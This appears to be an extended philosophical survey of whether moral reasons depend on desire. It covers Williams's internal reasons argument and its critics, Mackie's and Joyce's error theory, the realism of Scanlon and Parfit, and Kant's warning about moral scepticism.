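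Even if a moving speech from his family made Owen want to enlist, that would not be enough for a defender of external reasons, because a moving speech can persuade people of almost anything. Owen has to acquire the motive because he comes to believe that he has a reason, and he has to reach that belief by thinking about the matter correctly. Williams concluded that the family's claim must imply that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist "whatever motivations he originally had". But deliberation, as Williams described it, starts from motives a person already has. If Owen could reach the desire to enlist by deliberating from his present motives, he had an internal reason all along, and if he could not, he has no motive "to deliberate from".

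If Owen wanted to do whatever he had reason to do, as any rational person might, he would want to enlist as soon as he believed that he had a reason to. Williams replied that this explains how the belief would move Owen, but not what would make the belief true.

*Are External Reasons Impossible?* (Cohon, 1986) defends Williams against the worry that it is unfair to make Owen reason his way to a desire when the man who wants gin did not have to. The man has no reason to look for gin until he wants some, and the desire then gives him the reason. Owen is supposed to have a reason to enlist before he has any desire to, so something other than a desire must make the reason his. Williams could suggest only that correct deliberation would produce the desire.

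### The charge of bluff

Williams thought that people who seem to be talking about external reasons often mean something more modest. They may hope that the other person cares after all, which is an optimistic claim about an internal reason. Or they may mean little more than that things would be better if the person did as they say. Williams had no objection to moral criticism either. The friend can call Martin selfish, inconsiderate or cruel, and he may be right. (Williams later wrote about what such blame can achieve.)

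Someone can make all these criticisms without accusing Martin of reasoning badly. In Williams's view, someone who insists that Martin has a *reason* to pay, whatever he cares about, seems to be adding that Martin is irrational. If the speaker has given up any claim about what Martin could be brought to care about, that suggestion is "bluff". Williams denied that people with purely selfish motives must be irrational, writing that "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality". But he did not think that rationality is only a matter of selfishness or of finding means to ends.

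The charge of bluff suggests a clearer route to distrust than Foot's remark about people who obscurely sense a deception. If Martin asks what mistake he has made and the friend cannot name one, Martin has caught him out and may take the rest of what he says about morality less seriously. This is only a guess about how people react, and Williams did not offer it as an explanation of moral scepticism. It also applies to fewer conversations than one might expect. The friend is bluffing only if he claims that Martin has reasoned badly, and people who are angry enough to call someone a cheat seldom call him irrational as well.

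Williams also used the Wingraves to argue against philosophers who believe in external reasons. These philosophers would probably say that Owen's family is wrong to think he has a reason to enlist. But the family almost certainly did not mean that rational deliberation would lead him to the army. So if talk of external reasons implies a claim about rational deliberation, the philosophers have to explain why the same words mean something different when the Wingraves use them. This is awkward for Williams too, since he proposed that implication. A defender of external reasons can say that the Wingraves meant only that family honour counts in favour of enlisting, and that they were wrong.

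### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Cohon defends Williams against the charge of unfairness, but she thinks his argument fails at two other points. One is his claim that only something that motivates a person can explain their intentional action. Williams needs "motivates" to refer to an element of the person's motivational set that the action would serve. Cohon argues that the claim is probably false in this sense, and that it assumes much of what he wants to prove. It sounds undeniable because in everyday speech whatever gets someone to act "motivates" them. She describes a man who makes a packed lunch every evening and makes one tonight out of habit, although he knows he is eating in a restaurant tomorrow. Another person believes Smith would make a better chairman but votes for Johnson, influenced by Johnson's powerful personality. Both act intentionally, and we can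 easily explain what they do, but neither action serves anything they want.

These examples do not help Owen's family much. The voter presumably admires Johnson, and Williams included emotional reactions of this kind in the motivational set. More importantly, making an unwanted sandwich is a poor model for acting on a reason. Cohon accepts that a defender of external reasons needs cases where the action is both clearly rational and independent of the person's motivations.

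Her other objection is more serious. Williams insisted that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he accepted that imagination can create new desires. He thought this vagueness harmless because it means only that we sometimes can't tell what reasons a person has. But he also wanted to show that no rational process could give Owen a motive unconnected with those he already had. Williams cannot rule out such a process without a clearer account of which processes are rational.

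Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, made an objection that bears more directly on Kant. She distinguished "content skepticism", the doubt that pure reason tells people what to do, from "motivational skepticism", the doubt that it can move them to do it. Someone who suspects that Kant's tests for contradiction never rule anything out is a content skeptic. Hume and Williams seem to offer an independent argument for motivational skepticism, but Korsgaard argued that motivational skepticism always depends on content skepticism.

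Suppose that reason by itself requires people to keep their promises. A fully rational person would then be disposed to keep them, and Martin's indifference would show that he is not fully rational, not that the requirement is powerless. Similarly, a student's failure to be convinced by a valid proof does not show that the proof is weak. To rule out such a requirement, Williams would have to assume that reason only works out how to satisfy or reconcile the motives people already have. He would then be assuming that pure reason has no requirements of its own, which is what Kantians deny.

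Korsgaard agreed with Williams that reasons must be capable of motivating people. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, quotes her as saying that if pure practical reason exists, our motivational set must include something that makes us able to respond to it. A Kantian reason would then be an internal reason that everyone has. Williams later wrote that he had "no basic disagreement" with her on this point, and he even attributed to Kant the view that all reasons are internal.

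So Williams's argument does not refute Kant, even if it succeeds. But Korsgaard's objection shows only what would follow if pure reason had requirements. She still needed to say what those requirements were, which she tried to do in later work. Cohon sets defenders of external reasons a very similar task. They have to find considerations that would move any well-informed person who was thinking rationally, whatever that person wanted, and explain what error a person makes if the considerations don't move them. In 1986 she knew of nobody who had done this.

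### Coming to see a reason by conversion

McDowell already held that people may fail to see a moral reason without being irrational, and he looked for a way to defend external reasons without accusing such people of irrationality. In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995) he praised Williams's account of internal reasons as subtle and flexible, and explained that it implied ethical considerations give reasons only to people whose motives they already appeal to or can be made to appeal to. McDowell replied that people need not reach the correct view by deliberating correctly. According to Finlay, he thought they might reach it by something more like conversion.

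On this view, Martin might one day come to see his colleague's need as a reason to pay. He might then say, correctly, that it had always been a reason and he had been blind to it. He need not have reached this view by deliberating soundly from his earlier motives. Finlay mentions a related suggestion by the American philosopher Elijah Millgram, that a person may need certain experiences to recognise a reason. This is plausible, since a man who has never looked after anyone may have to sit up with a frightened patient before he sees the fear as a reason to stay.

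According to *Reasons Internalism* (2017), McDowell holds that a reason must, roughly, be able to motivate an ideally virtuous version of the person, a view philosophers call "externalist" in some contexts and "internalist" in others. Williams would have called it externalist, because the virtuous version of Martin may have motives that the real Martin could never reach by deliberating.

Finlay reports that Williams conceded to McDowell that it had been a mistake to make "irrational" the crucial word, but still insisted that a statement about someone's reasons should be about that person in particular, and not just apply a general judgement about how people ought to be. If Martin has a reason to pay simply because a virtuous debtor would be moved to pay, then so does every debtor in his position, and we have learned nothing about Martin. McDowell could answer that moral reasons are supposed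 to work this way. When a doctor tells a patient that smoking is bad for him, the claim is true of that patient even though the doctor could say the same to others.

But people can be converted to almost anything, so conversion does not show who is right. Owen might suddenly come to see the honour of the Wingraves as a reason to enlist, and he too would say that he had been blind. McDowell can distinguish the two men by saying that a virtuous person would see what Martin now sees but not what Owen thinks he sees. His view therefore depends on a standard of virtue that the conversion itself does not support. Appealing to that standard would not have persuaded Martin before his conversion either, since he did not care what a virtuous person would see.

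McDowell's reply avoids the charge of bluff. A friend who accepted it could say that Martin was failing to see something, without having to claim that he had made a mistake in reasoning. But it is then hard to tell what "you have a reason to pay" adds to "an honest man would pay", which Martin has already accepted.

### Which argument did Williams give?

The objections so far concern what reason can require, what can motivate people and how they come to see reasons. Finlay thinks most critics have misunderstood Williams, whose argument was about what it *means* to say that someone has a reason. On the usual interpretation, Williams argued as follows. A consideration is a reason for a person only if believing it could motivate them. Believing it could motivate them only if something in their motivational set would make it do so. An external reason, by definition, has no such connection to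 the set, so there are no external reasons.

Two parts of this argument are ambiguous. "Could motivate them" may mean that the belief would motivate them if they were ideally rational, or only that it would if they deliberated soundly, with a good imagination, valid reasoning and no false beliefs. The motivational set may contain only desires and similar states, or any disposition to be moved. Finlay combines these readings to get four versions of the argument.

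| Finlay's name for the version | When a reason must motivate the person | What the motivational set contains | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational instrumentalist | If they were ideally rational | Desires and similar states | It assumes that reason cannot require people to have certain desires. |
| Modest internalist | If they were ideally rational | Any disposition to be moved | It assumes that the real person's dispositions limit what could move an ideally rational version of them. |
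| Humean motivation | If they deliberated soundly | Desires and similar states | It assumes, without evidence, that a new belief could not produce a motive by itself. |
| Incoherence | If they deliberated soundly | Any disposition to be moved | Its first premise already amounts to denying that there are external reasons. |

Finlay argues that none of the four versions fits what Williams wrote. Williams explicitly rejected the sub-Humean model and allowed that a belief can move someone, so he does not seem to have had the narrow set in mind. But he also described deliberation as starting from existing motives, and people do not ordinarily deliberate from a bare disposition to be moved. The versions about ideal rationality fit badly with his insistence that we should learn something about the actual person from their reasons.

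Finlay's alternative goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that to justify an action by giving a reason is to explain it by the person's beliefs and desires. The petrol example shows a problem with this view, since the man's beliefs and desires would explain why he drank from the bottle without giving him a reason to drink. Finlay thinks Williams corrected the view. On this corrected view, to call a fact a reason for someone to act is to say that it explains why they would be motivated to act *if they deliberated soundly*. The fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for the man to drink from it because it explains why he would want to if he had his facts right. He must also be able to discover this explanation by deliberating, so a buried wish he is unaware of may not give him a reason.

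Finlay argues that the test should be sound deliberation and not, say, kindness, because people talk about reasons in order to influence one another. If the friend told Martin that he would pay if he cared about morality, Martin could agree and keep the money. But almost anyone who is deliberating wants to get the facts right and reason well. If Martin learns that he would want to pay if he did both, this puts some pressure on him even though he cares nothing for morality.

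If this is what "reason" means, an external reason for Owen would have to be a fact that explains why he would want to enlist after sound deliberation, independently of anything in his psychology. Owen could never have evidence for such a claim, because what he would want after deliberating depends on what he is like. His tendency to do whatever he believes he has reason to do gives him no grounds for believing that family honour is a reason, since it would have moved him just as well if he had believed that anything else was a reason. Finlay compares relying on this tendency to Baron Munchausen's lifting himself out of a swamp by his own hair. On this reading, Williams was arguing against philosophers such as Thomas Nagel, who held in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that people can recognise a reason without knowing anything about their own psychology.

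Finlay's reading best supports the complaint that external reasons are obscure. On the standard readings, we understand what an external reason would be, and Williams tries to show that there are none or that the idea contradicts itself. Finlay instead reads Williams as asking what people come to believe when they come to believe that they have an external reason, a question Williams pressed again in 1989. This reading may also explain why Williams could not decide whether statements about external reasons are false, incoherent or misleadingly expressed. Speakers who accept his account of what a reason is are making a claim that cannot be true, and those who mean something else have yet to say what they mean.

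They may be able to say it, though. Finlay does not defend the argument he finds in Williams, and he thinks its weakest point is probably the claim about meaning. He suggests that even if every reason explains something, it may explain why acting would be good in some respect rather than why anyone would act. The colleague's need would then be a reason for Martin to pay, whatever Martin wants, and there is nothing obscure about that. Other philosophers deny that "reason" has an informative definition and do not regard this as a defect. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines newer arguments for Williams's conclusion that appeal to reasons for belief, to the ways people reason with one another and to the nature of good deliberation, and finds none of them sufficient.

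Martin might accept that paying would be good in some respect and still ask what that has to do with him. Williams would have let the friend tell Martin that paying would do some good, but not that Martin was irrational if he did not care.

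## If unconditional authority is an illusion, is morality an illusion too?

Foot and Williams doubted that morality gives everyone a reason to comply, but both went on calling people dishonest or cruel. Other philosophers who share this doubt go further and argue that if nobody has a reason to keep promises regardless of what they want, then breaking a promise is not wrong, just as nothing is a sin if God does not exist. If they are right, the friend is saying something false when he tells Martin that it would be wrong to keep the money.

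### Mackie's argument from queerness

Mackie, in *Ethics* (1977), opened with the statement that there are no objective values. An objective value, in his sense, would settle what people are to do whatever anyone wanted, and he called such a thing "objectively prescriptive". Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, explains the idea through Mackie's account of the word "good". A good car meets the requirements of drivers, and a good chess move meets those of a player who is trying to win. But people who call an act morally good seem to mean that it meets requirements nobody has set, or what Joyce describes as "laws for which there is no law-maker". (Anscombe had complained of much the same thing.)

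Mackie's "argument from queerness" against such values has two parts. The metaphysical part is that they would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". Mackie thought Plato's Form of the Good gave a vivid picture of them, because anyone who knew it would know what to pursue and feel an overriding motive to pursue it. Similarly, wrong acts would have "not-to-be-doneness" built into them. Martin's keeping the money would have this feature as well as ordinary ones, such as leaving his colleague two hundred pounds short.

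The epistemological part concerns how anyone could find this out. Martin can check by familiar means that he made a promise, that the money is due on Friday and that his colleague needs it, but none of this would reveal the not-to-be-doneness. To detect that, he would need a special faculty of moral perception or intuition, unlike the ways people know about everything else. Mackie also questioned how the moral fact connects with the ordinary ones. If keeping the money is wrong *because* Martin promised to repay it, the "because" must stand for some connection in the world, and Mackie could not see what it might be.

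*Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a handout for a Harvard course, points out that the argument depends on experience of what the world contains. That makes it more like the case against ghosts than like a proof in mathematics. Strangeness alone does not count for much, since physicists accept some very odd things because those things explain what instruments record. Mackie thought he could explain people's moral convictions without objective values, by saying that people project their own attitudes onto the world. If he was right, the not-to-be-doneness explains nothing. His opponents can answer that not everything real has to explain what we observe. Mackie advised them to look for "companions in guilt", equally strange things that everyone accepts, and several realists have done so.

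An "objectively prescriptive" value could be one that necessarily *motivates* whoever recognises it, as the comparison with Plato suggests, or one that necessarily gives people a *reason* to act. Joyce concluded that he could not show that ordinary moral talk depends on the first idea. Martin, for example, seems to recognise that cheating is wrong without being moved. Joyce based his argument on the second idea.

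### From missing reasons to untrue claims

Joyce begins with European explorers in the South Pacific, where the islanders called certain acts *tapu*. The word implied a kind of pollution that could lie in objects, pass to people by touch and come off with ritual washing. An explorer who did not believe in such pollution would conclude that nothing was tapu, no matter how well the islanders agreed on when to use the word. European chemists of the time likewise agreed that a flame was phlogiston escaping from a burning body, but phlogiston did not exist.

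Most false beliefs do not ruin a concept in this way. Joyce calls the beliefs that do "non-negotiable", and he suggests a test for them. Suppose we meet speakers of an unknown language who use a word much as we use "phlogiston", but who deny that bodies store phlogiston and release it when they burn. If we would refuse to translate their word as "phlogiston", the belief they deny is a non-negotiable part of our concept. Once chemists found that this belief was false, they had to give up phlogiston altogether.

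Joyce thinks that morality is in the same position, for this reason:

1. Anyone who says that an act is morally wrong implies that people have a reason not to do it, whatever their desires and interests.
2. Nobody has reasons of that kind.
3. So claims that an act is morally wrong are untrue.

(He prefers "untrue" to "false" because some philosophers hold that a sentence about something non-existent, such as the present king of France, is neither true nor false.)

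To support the first premise, Joyce asks why people use moral language when they could simply say what they want. If the friend says "I want you to pay", Martin can answer that he doesn't care what the friend wants. If the friend says that paying is morally required, he seems to give Martin a reason to pay, because Martin, "like everyone else, is bound by the prescriptions of morality". Joyce thinks moral talk has more influence than stating a want because it seems to give people such reasons.

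For the second premise he relied largely on the link Williams had drawn between reasons and motives. The American philosopher R. Jay Wallace, reviewing *The Myth of Morality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, found this part of the book disappointing. He objected, much as McDowell had to Foot, that a desire may be a response to a reason rather than its source. So even if people never act without a desire, their reasons may not depend on their desires.

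### Does "wrong" promise everyone a reason?

The first premise of Joyce's argument is about what moral words mean, and the second is about what exists. Foot can accept the second and escape the conclusion by denying the first, since she thought a moral "ought" can apply to people without giving them a reason. Similarly, Williams's position becomes moral scepticism only if one adds the first premise. Lillehammer, in *Projection, Indeterminacy and Moral Skepticism*, observes that Williams's view of external reasons broadly fits what Mackie and Joyce say about morality.

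Joyce noticed that an error theorist can use the critics' views against each other. People who believe in unconditional reasons usually insist that morality claims to provide them, which helps the error theorist against Foot, and Foot's doubts about such reasons help against the believers. But the argument works only if morality does claim to provide unconditional reasons and no such reasons exist. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 49 per cent confident that both are true.

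Joyce's own test gives Foot some support on the first premise. Suppose the explorers had met people who had a word for cruelty, theft and broken promises, taught their children to avoid these things, and felt guilty when they did them. Suppose also that the elders, when asked whether a man who cared about nobody had a reason to behave, said that he probably did not and that this was why they watched him. It would still be odd not to translate their word as "wrong". Joyce even remarks that if "tapu" had been merely a strong prohibition, the explorer could have translated it as "morally forbidden". He would presumably answer that a strong prohibition already implies a reason for everyone, but that is the point in dispute. Moral language also influences people more than a bare wish does, but this does not settle the dispute either, because people's dislike of being called cheats could explain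 it.

Even some error theorists have doubts about the premise. Wouter Kalf, who defends the theory in his doctoral thesis, calls the usual attempt to derive it from the meaning of moral statements "highly problematic". He prefers to argue that wrongness would bring such reasons with it whether or not anyone meant this by the word, just as water contains hydrogen even though people talked about water for centuries without knowing this. This avoids the dispute about meaning, but its defenders then have to show what wrongness would be like if it existed, and Foot would give a different account of that too.

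Joyce has also changed his approach. Moberger and Olson (2025) say in *How to Argue for the Error Theory* that his book *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024) uses a collection of arguments, and that he criticises both Mackie and his own earlier work for relying too heavily on one or two. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) identifies three main arguments: that moral facts have no place in the natural world, that moral intuitions are untrustworthy, and that moral facts would require moral responsibility. Jaquet finds none of them persuasive. Foot's response may not protect her against all three, but the last two have little to do with the mystery of moral reasons.

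Joyce still maintains that ordinary speakers believe in robust moral facts, since they expect a sincere moral judgement to express a belief. Sinclair (2025) rejects this in *Richard Joyce’s Argument by Elimination for Moral Error Theory*. The argument does seem weak, since people also expect a sincere claim about etiquette to express a belief, and nobody concludes that they believe in robust facts about etiquette.

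### Was Mackie a nihilist?

Mackie invented the term "error theory", and nearly everyone has taken him to hold that nothing is right or wrong. Berker (2019) argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that this is a misreading. On Berker's interpretation, Mackie thought that moral values exist but depend on people's desires, choices and decisions, and that people mistakenly assume in their ordinary moral thinking that these values are objective.

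Mackie never said that there are no moral values. Berker counted forty-six places where he said there are no objective values and fourteen where he said there are no objective moral values. Mackie called his view "subjectivism", and he spent the second half of the book working out which moral principles to adopt. Critics have often made fun of him for this. Gilbert Harman said it was almost as if Mackie had proved that God does not exist and then asked whether He is wise and loving. Berker thinks there is nothing to laugh at, since Mackie believed that people make morality and wanted to help them make it well. In a book he finished shortly before he died, Mackie described his view as "an adequate reply to nihilism about value".

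Berker uses Mackie's comparison with colours to explain how a moral judgement can be true even if it contains a false assumption. People may ordinarily assume that a shovel's redness lies on its surface just as they see it. Even if physics shows that this is wrong, "That shovel is red" is still true.

The evidence is strong, but some of it points the other way. Berker admits that Mackie also called himself a moral sceptic, and that in one passage Mackie seems to accept the claim that value statements are neither true nor false as a loose statement of his thesis. Kalf (2018), in *Mackie’s Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, keeps to the traditional reading, on which we talk as if moral properties existed although they do not. Berker also complains that Mackie left his subjectivism vague by not saying which attitudes create a moral standard or what happens when people's standards conflict.

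If Berker is right, Mackie, like Foot, thought that ordinary people overestimate morality's authority but did not think that this makes moral judgements untrue. They would still differ about how deep the mistake goes, because Mackie believed that it was built into the conventional meaning of moral words. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Error Theory* describes Jonas Olson's distinction between "standard" error theories, on which all the judgements in question are untrue, and "moderate" ones. On Berker's reading, Mackie's theory would be moderate. In *Reinventing Ethics*, Ridge asks of a similar reading in what sense such a morality can still guide anyone, and it is fair to ask the same of Berker's. Ridge thinks that Mackie could answer by drawing on his assumptions about rationality.

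### The morality system

In the last chapter of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams tried to explain why losing unconditional authority can look like losing everything. He blamed what he called "the morality system", a way of thinking about ethics that goes back to Plato and has its purest form in Kant. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, lists nine of its commitments, including that nobody can escape moral obligations, that only another obligation can override an obligation, and that blame is always for what people do voluntarily. Williams thought ethics was much broader than this, and he was sceptical about the system, not about ethics. He believed that almost everyone accepts part of the system and that philosophers had not simply made it up.

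In *A Shelter from Luck*, Queloz reconstructs the system's appeal. How talented, healthy and loved people are depends on luck, and many of us would like something that matters more than all this and is equally open to everyone. Moral worth can be that thing only if it is the supreme value, since otherwise it would be a consolation prize. It cannot depend on the results of what people do, which are subject to luck, or on kind feelings, which depend on temperament and upbringing, and these are matters of luck too. So everyone must already have the motive for acting morally, perhaps just by being rational, and people must deserve blame only for choices that are completely their own.

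This helps explain why anyone would want moral reasons to be independent of desire. If Martin could see a reason to pay only by caring about his colleague, a man who had an affectionate childhood would find it easier to be good than Martin would, and Martin could complain that this was unfair. Unconditional authority seems to put the two men on equal terms.

Yet no human choice is free of luck in the way the system demands. Queloz uses blame to illustrate two reactions to this. Some people conclude that nobody ever deserves blame, because no action meets the standard. Others conclude that the standard was too high, and keep distinguishing between a debtor who withholds the money on purpose and one who has mixed up the dates. Both groups agree about the facts, but the first still accepts the system's standard. Queloz compares them to atheists who agree with Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov that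 everything is permitted if there is no God.

Williams thought that the system itself encourages the first reaction. It "makes people think that, without its very special obligation, there is only inclination", and that without completely free choice there is only force. Someone who accepts this and then stops believing in the special obligation may see no important difference between persuading Martin to pay and bullying him into it.

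This explains why people may be tempted to move from "no unconditional authority" to "no morality", but it does not show that the move is a mistake. Joyce argued, rather than assumed, that the system's standard is part of what moral words mean, and his argument needs a separate answer. Queloz says the sceptic's attitude is ethically bad because it does not help us to live, and that the sceptic need not have made any cognitive error. An error theorist could agree that his conclusion is unhelpful and still think it true.

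However, Joyce's practical advice seems to rest on an all-or-nothing choice. He asked whether people who accept his conclusion should abolish moral talk or keep it as a useful fiction. He recommended the fiction, in which a person tempted to cheat would think "that would be wrong" without believing it. Wallace doubted that this would work, and compared it to resisting a cigarette by telling yourself that smoking is illegal when you know it isn't. In *Morality*, a review of Joyce's later book, Morris (2025) raises a similar worry and adds that Joyce assumes without much evidence that morality does more good than harm.

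Wallace, crediting Williams, suggested that people could stop claiming that fairness and decency give everyone a reason, and still value them. Chemists had no use for phlogiston once they had a better explanation of burning, but people can go on valuing fairness because it is more than a theory about reasons. Wallace believed in unconditional reasons, so he did not need this option, but it is the obvious one for anyone who accepts Joyce's second premise and still wants people to do things like pay their debts.

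### Reasons that need no further ground

The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit reject that second premise. They hold that some facts are reasons for people to act whether or not those people care, and that nothing more basic makes them reasons. On their view, the colleague's need can simply count in favour of Martin's paying, and this needs no deeper explanation.

Scanlon's *Being Realistic About Reasons* (2014) answers the charge of queerness with a comparison to mathematics. People find out whether there is a prime number between 13 and 18 by doing arithmetic, without first looking for numbers among the contents of the universe. Scanlon thinks that they similarly find out whether something is a reason by thinking about reasons. According to a New York Review of Books article on the book, he wants to refute the assumption that a standard from outside morality or mathematics has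 to show whether wrongness or numbers are real. Defenders of morality who accept this assumption look for moral objects that resemble the objects of physics, which the article calls "a fairly hopeless enterprise". H. A. Prichard had made a similar complaint about people who demand a reason to do their duty.

This also gives Scanlon an answer to the epistemological part of Mackie's argument. According to the abstract in *Scanlon's Locke Lectures 2009 (audio)* (2009), we can discover truths about reasons "by thinking carefully about reasons in the usual way". That requires no special faculty. Scanlon's position also differs from Korsgaard's. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Realistic About Reasons*, he does not try to derive reasons from the idea of a rational agent or from facts about the natural world. So he can say that Martin has a reason to pay without first proving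 that Martin contradicts himself or falls short as an agent.

This defence may be too easy. If every way of thinking may set its own standards, the islanders could say that they discover what is tapu by thinking carefully about tapu. Scanlon requires that claims made in one domain not conflict with those made in another, which rules out a pollution that is supposed to spread by touch but not the claims of Foot's devotee of etiquette. Scanlon can only reply that when we think carefully about the matter, we do not find the reasons the devotee claims to see.

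The comparison with reasons for belief is harder to reject. Suppose Martin wants to believe that he never promised to repay the money, but then finds a note of the promise in his own handwriting. The note gives him a reason to believe that he promised, even if he does not care about the truth and would be happier without it. So there seem to be reasons that hold whatever a person wants, and hardly anybody finds them queer. An argument against all unconditional reasons therefore threatens to leave nobody with a reason to believe it. Joyce needs such reasons if he thinks that his readers ought to accept his conclusion whether or not they would like it to be true.

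Some error theorists accept that moral reasons and reasons for belief either both exist or both fail to exist, and conclude that neither exists. The philosopher Bart Streumer holds that no judgement about reasons of any kind is true, and adds that nobody can fully believe this. Other error theorists deny that reasons for belief are like moral reasons. They can say that the handwritten note makes it likely that Martin promised, and that this is a fact about evidence rather than a mysterious demand on what he believes. They can then offer evidence for their theory without claiming that anyone has an unconditional reason to accept it.

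The second reply is better, but it has a consequence that most people reject. If "evidence" implies nothing about what people have reason to believe, then a man who ignores overwhelming evidence because he doesn't care about the truth has made no mistake about his reasons. On the other hand, the comparison gives only limited support to *moral* reasons. Believing something means taking it to be true, so evidence bears on every belief. It is much less obvious that acting has any aim that would make a colleague's need bear on everything Martin does. The realist has shown that a reason can be independent of desire without being absurd, but still has to argue that the colleague's need is such a reason.

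### Two accusations of nihilism

Parfit went further in *On What Matters* (2011), arguing that if all reasons came from desires, nothing would matter. He imagined a person who knows that some event will later cause him agony, but who has no desire to avoid this agony even after thinking carefully about the facts. On a desire-based theory, this person may have no reason to avoid the agony, which Parfit found impossible to believe. He also thought the problem arose in ordinary cases. A desire-based theory implies that we have no reason to want the things we want most, since we have reasons concerning those things only once we want them. Parfit did not see how desires we have no reason to have could give us reasons to act.

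Michael Huemer makes a related objection in *Moral Motivation*. Most philosophers who trace reasons to desires do not want to say that every action is as rational as any other, so they add conditions. They may say that we have a reason to do whatever we would want to do after vividly imagining the results. If imagining a famine would move us to give money, it seems plausible that we already have a reason to give. But a squeamish patient who vividly imagined his operation might run away, even though he has no reason to refuse it. Huemer believes that only the objective goodness of relieving hunger and having the operation can explain the difference. He concludes that without objective goodness, philosophers who trace reasons to desires will end up saying that no actual behaviour is irrational.

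Williams would not have to go that far. The patient presumably wants to be well but loses sight of this in his panic, so he is not deliberating soundly. Someone who gives to famine relief after picturing the famine need not have lost sight of anything. Parfit's example is harder for Williams, because the person in it has no relevant desire to lose sight of. As with the man who does not want his medicine, Williams has to say that there may be no reason, however hard that is to believe.

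Parfit and Williams can each accuse the other of inviting nihilism, but in different senses. Parfit's charge is that Williams's view, on which everything depends on desire, implies that nothing matters, even if people who hold it remain cheerful and kind. Williams's charge is that Parfit teaches people that nothing matters if there are no unconditional reasons, so those who stop believing in such reasons will think they have nothing left. Both charges could be correct, because Williams's view might have that implication, and teaching people that it does might make nihilists of those who lose their faith in realism.

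Parfit disagrees with Foot and Williams mainly about what it is for something to matter. Mackie discussed R. M. Hare's comparison of a world with objective values and a world without them. People in the two worlds might care about the same things and have the same experiences, so Hare concluded that there was no real difference between the worlds. Mackie replied that only the world with objective values contains something that "backs up and validates" part of what people care about. Parfit would agree and say that things matter only in that world. Foot and Williams could reply that a colleague's trouble matters *to* him and to his friends in both worlds, and that people who care about him need no further backing.

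Neither accusation shows that the opposing view is false. A theory can be true even if it is bleak or people draw foolish conclusions from it.

### Would knowing the moral truth settle what to do?

Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends the realist view that there are mind-independent truths about what people ought to do and that we know many of them. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) accepts this view but denies that it gives realists everything they have wanted. He argues that even if the realists are right and Martin knows it, Martin could still wonder what to do.

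His argument starts from the claim that there are many possible standards of conduct. One standard determines what Martin ought to do. A rival standard, on which people should repay only creditors who can make trouble for them, determines what he ought\* to do. It is a fact that he ought to pay, and also a fact that he ought\* not to. Martin can know both facts and still ask which standard to follow. If the friend tells him that he ought to follow the first, that is true, but it is also true that he ought\* to follow the second.

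A realist might answer that "ought" picks out a more natural or fundamental feature of the world than "ought\*" does. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites happen to share a chemical element. Their word then marks a more fundamental property, but that does not give them better taste. A realist might also answer that knowing what one ought to do closes the question of what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if "closed" describes a fact, there will be a rival fact about what is closed\*. If it expresses a commitment to act, then a commitment has settled the matter rather than knowledge.

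The argument does seem to show that people must still decide what to do, whatever facts they know. It is less clear that this is a defect in realism. Clarke-Doane says the argument covers every kind of "ought", including those about belief, so a person could also know what the evidence supports and wonder whether to go by evidence or evidence\*. Few people would conclude that knowing the evidence has no practical use. A realist can say that someone who knows he has decisive reason to pay, and asks whether to do it, lacks no information but is failing to respond to reasons as a rational person would. Clarke-Doane can answer that Martin may be perfectly rational\*.

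Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need to know moral truths to decide what to do. To rescue a drowning child, a person has to know that the child is drowning and that they can help, but not that helping would be good. An honest debtor may likewise think only of his colleague's need and of what he promised. Martin already knows about both. If he doesn't care about them, he may well not care about the further truth that they are reasons.

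## Should the sceptic's demand for a reason be answered at all?

Foot thought that lofty talk about the moral law makes some people distrust morality. Kant instead blamed philosophers' attempts to base morality on ordinary human motives. Others refuse to give Martin any reason to pay except that he owes the money, and think that anyone who offers another reason has misunderstood what morality is. If they are right, a friend who explains to Martin what promises do for people may make matters worse.

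### Kant's warning

In the *Groundwork*, Kant wrote that one "cannot better serve the wishes of those who ridicule all morality" than by conceding that ideas of duty come from experience alone. We can never be certain from experience that someone acted purely from duty, because a hidden selfish motive is always possible, and anyone who looks closely at human conduct keeps finding "the dear self, which is always thrusting itself forward". Kant admitted that an observer might come to doubt, especially with age, whether there is any true virtue in the world. If our idea of duty came from examples, we would then have to doubt duty as well.

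Kant denied that duty depends on examples. Reason commands what ought to happen, whether or not it ever does, so friends owe one another complete honesty even if there has never been a completely honest friend. He pointed out that many philosophers had put all human conduct down to self-love without doubting that morality was correct, and only regretted that people were too weak to live up to it. A low opinion of people therefore leads to doubts about duty only if one also believes that we learn our duty from experience. Stern (2010), in *Moral Scepticism and Agency*, reads the passage this way, and thinks Kant was using the people who ridicule morality to show where an empirical approach to ethics leads, rather than trying to refute them.

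Foot can accept most of this. She based her account of what honesty requires on facts about human good and harm, not on examples of pure honesty, and those facts would be the same if nobody had ever acted well. But the cynic still threatens her view, because if people really care only about themselves, hardly anyone has the unselfish desires that, on her account, give people reasons to be moral.

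Kant also made a claim about psychology. He believed that the thought of duty, with nothing added, influences people far more than any other incentive. Johann Georg Sulzer, a philosopher at the Prussian Academy of Sciences, had asked him in a letter why moral teaching achieves so little, however convincing it is. Kant's answer was that teachers look everywhere for motives to be good, and "in trying to strengthen their medicine they ruin it". They should instead describe an upright act that someone carried out under great temptation, with no thought of gain in this world or the next. Even fairly young children, he said, feel how far this surpasses an act with the slightest trace of another motive, and wish that they could act like that too. (In the surviving letter that scholars usually take to be the one Kant meant, Sulzer does not directly ask this question.)

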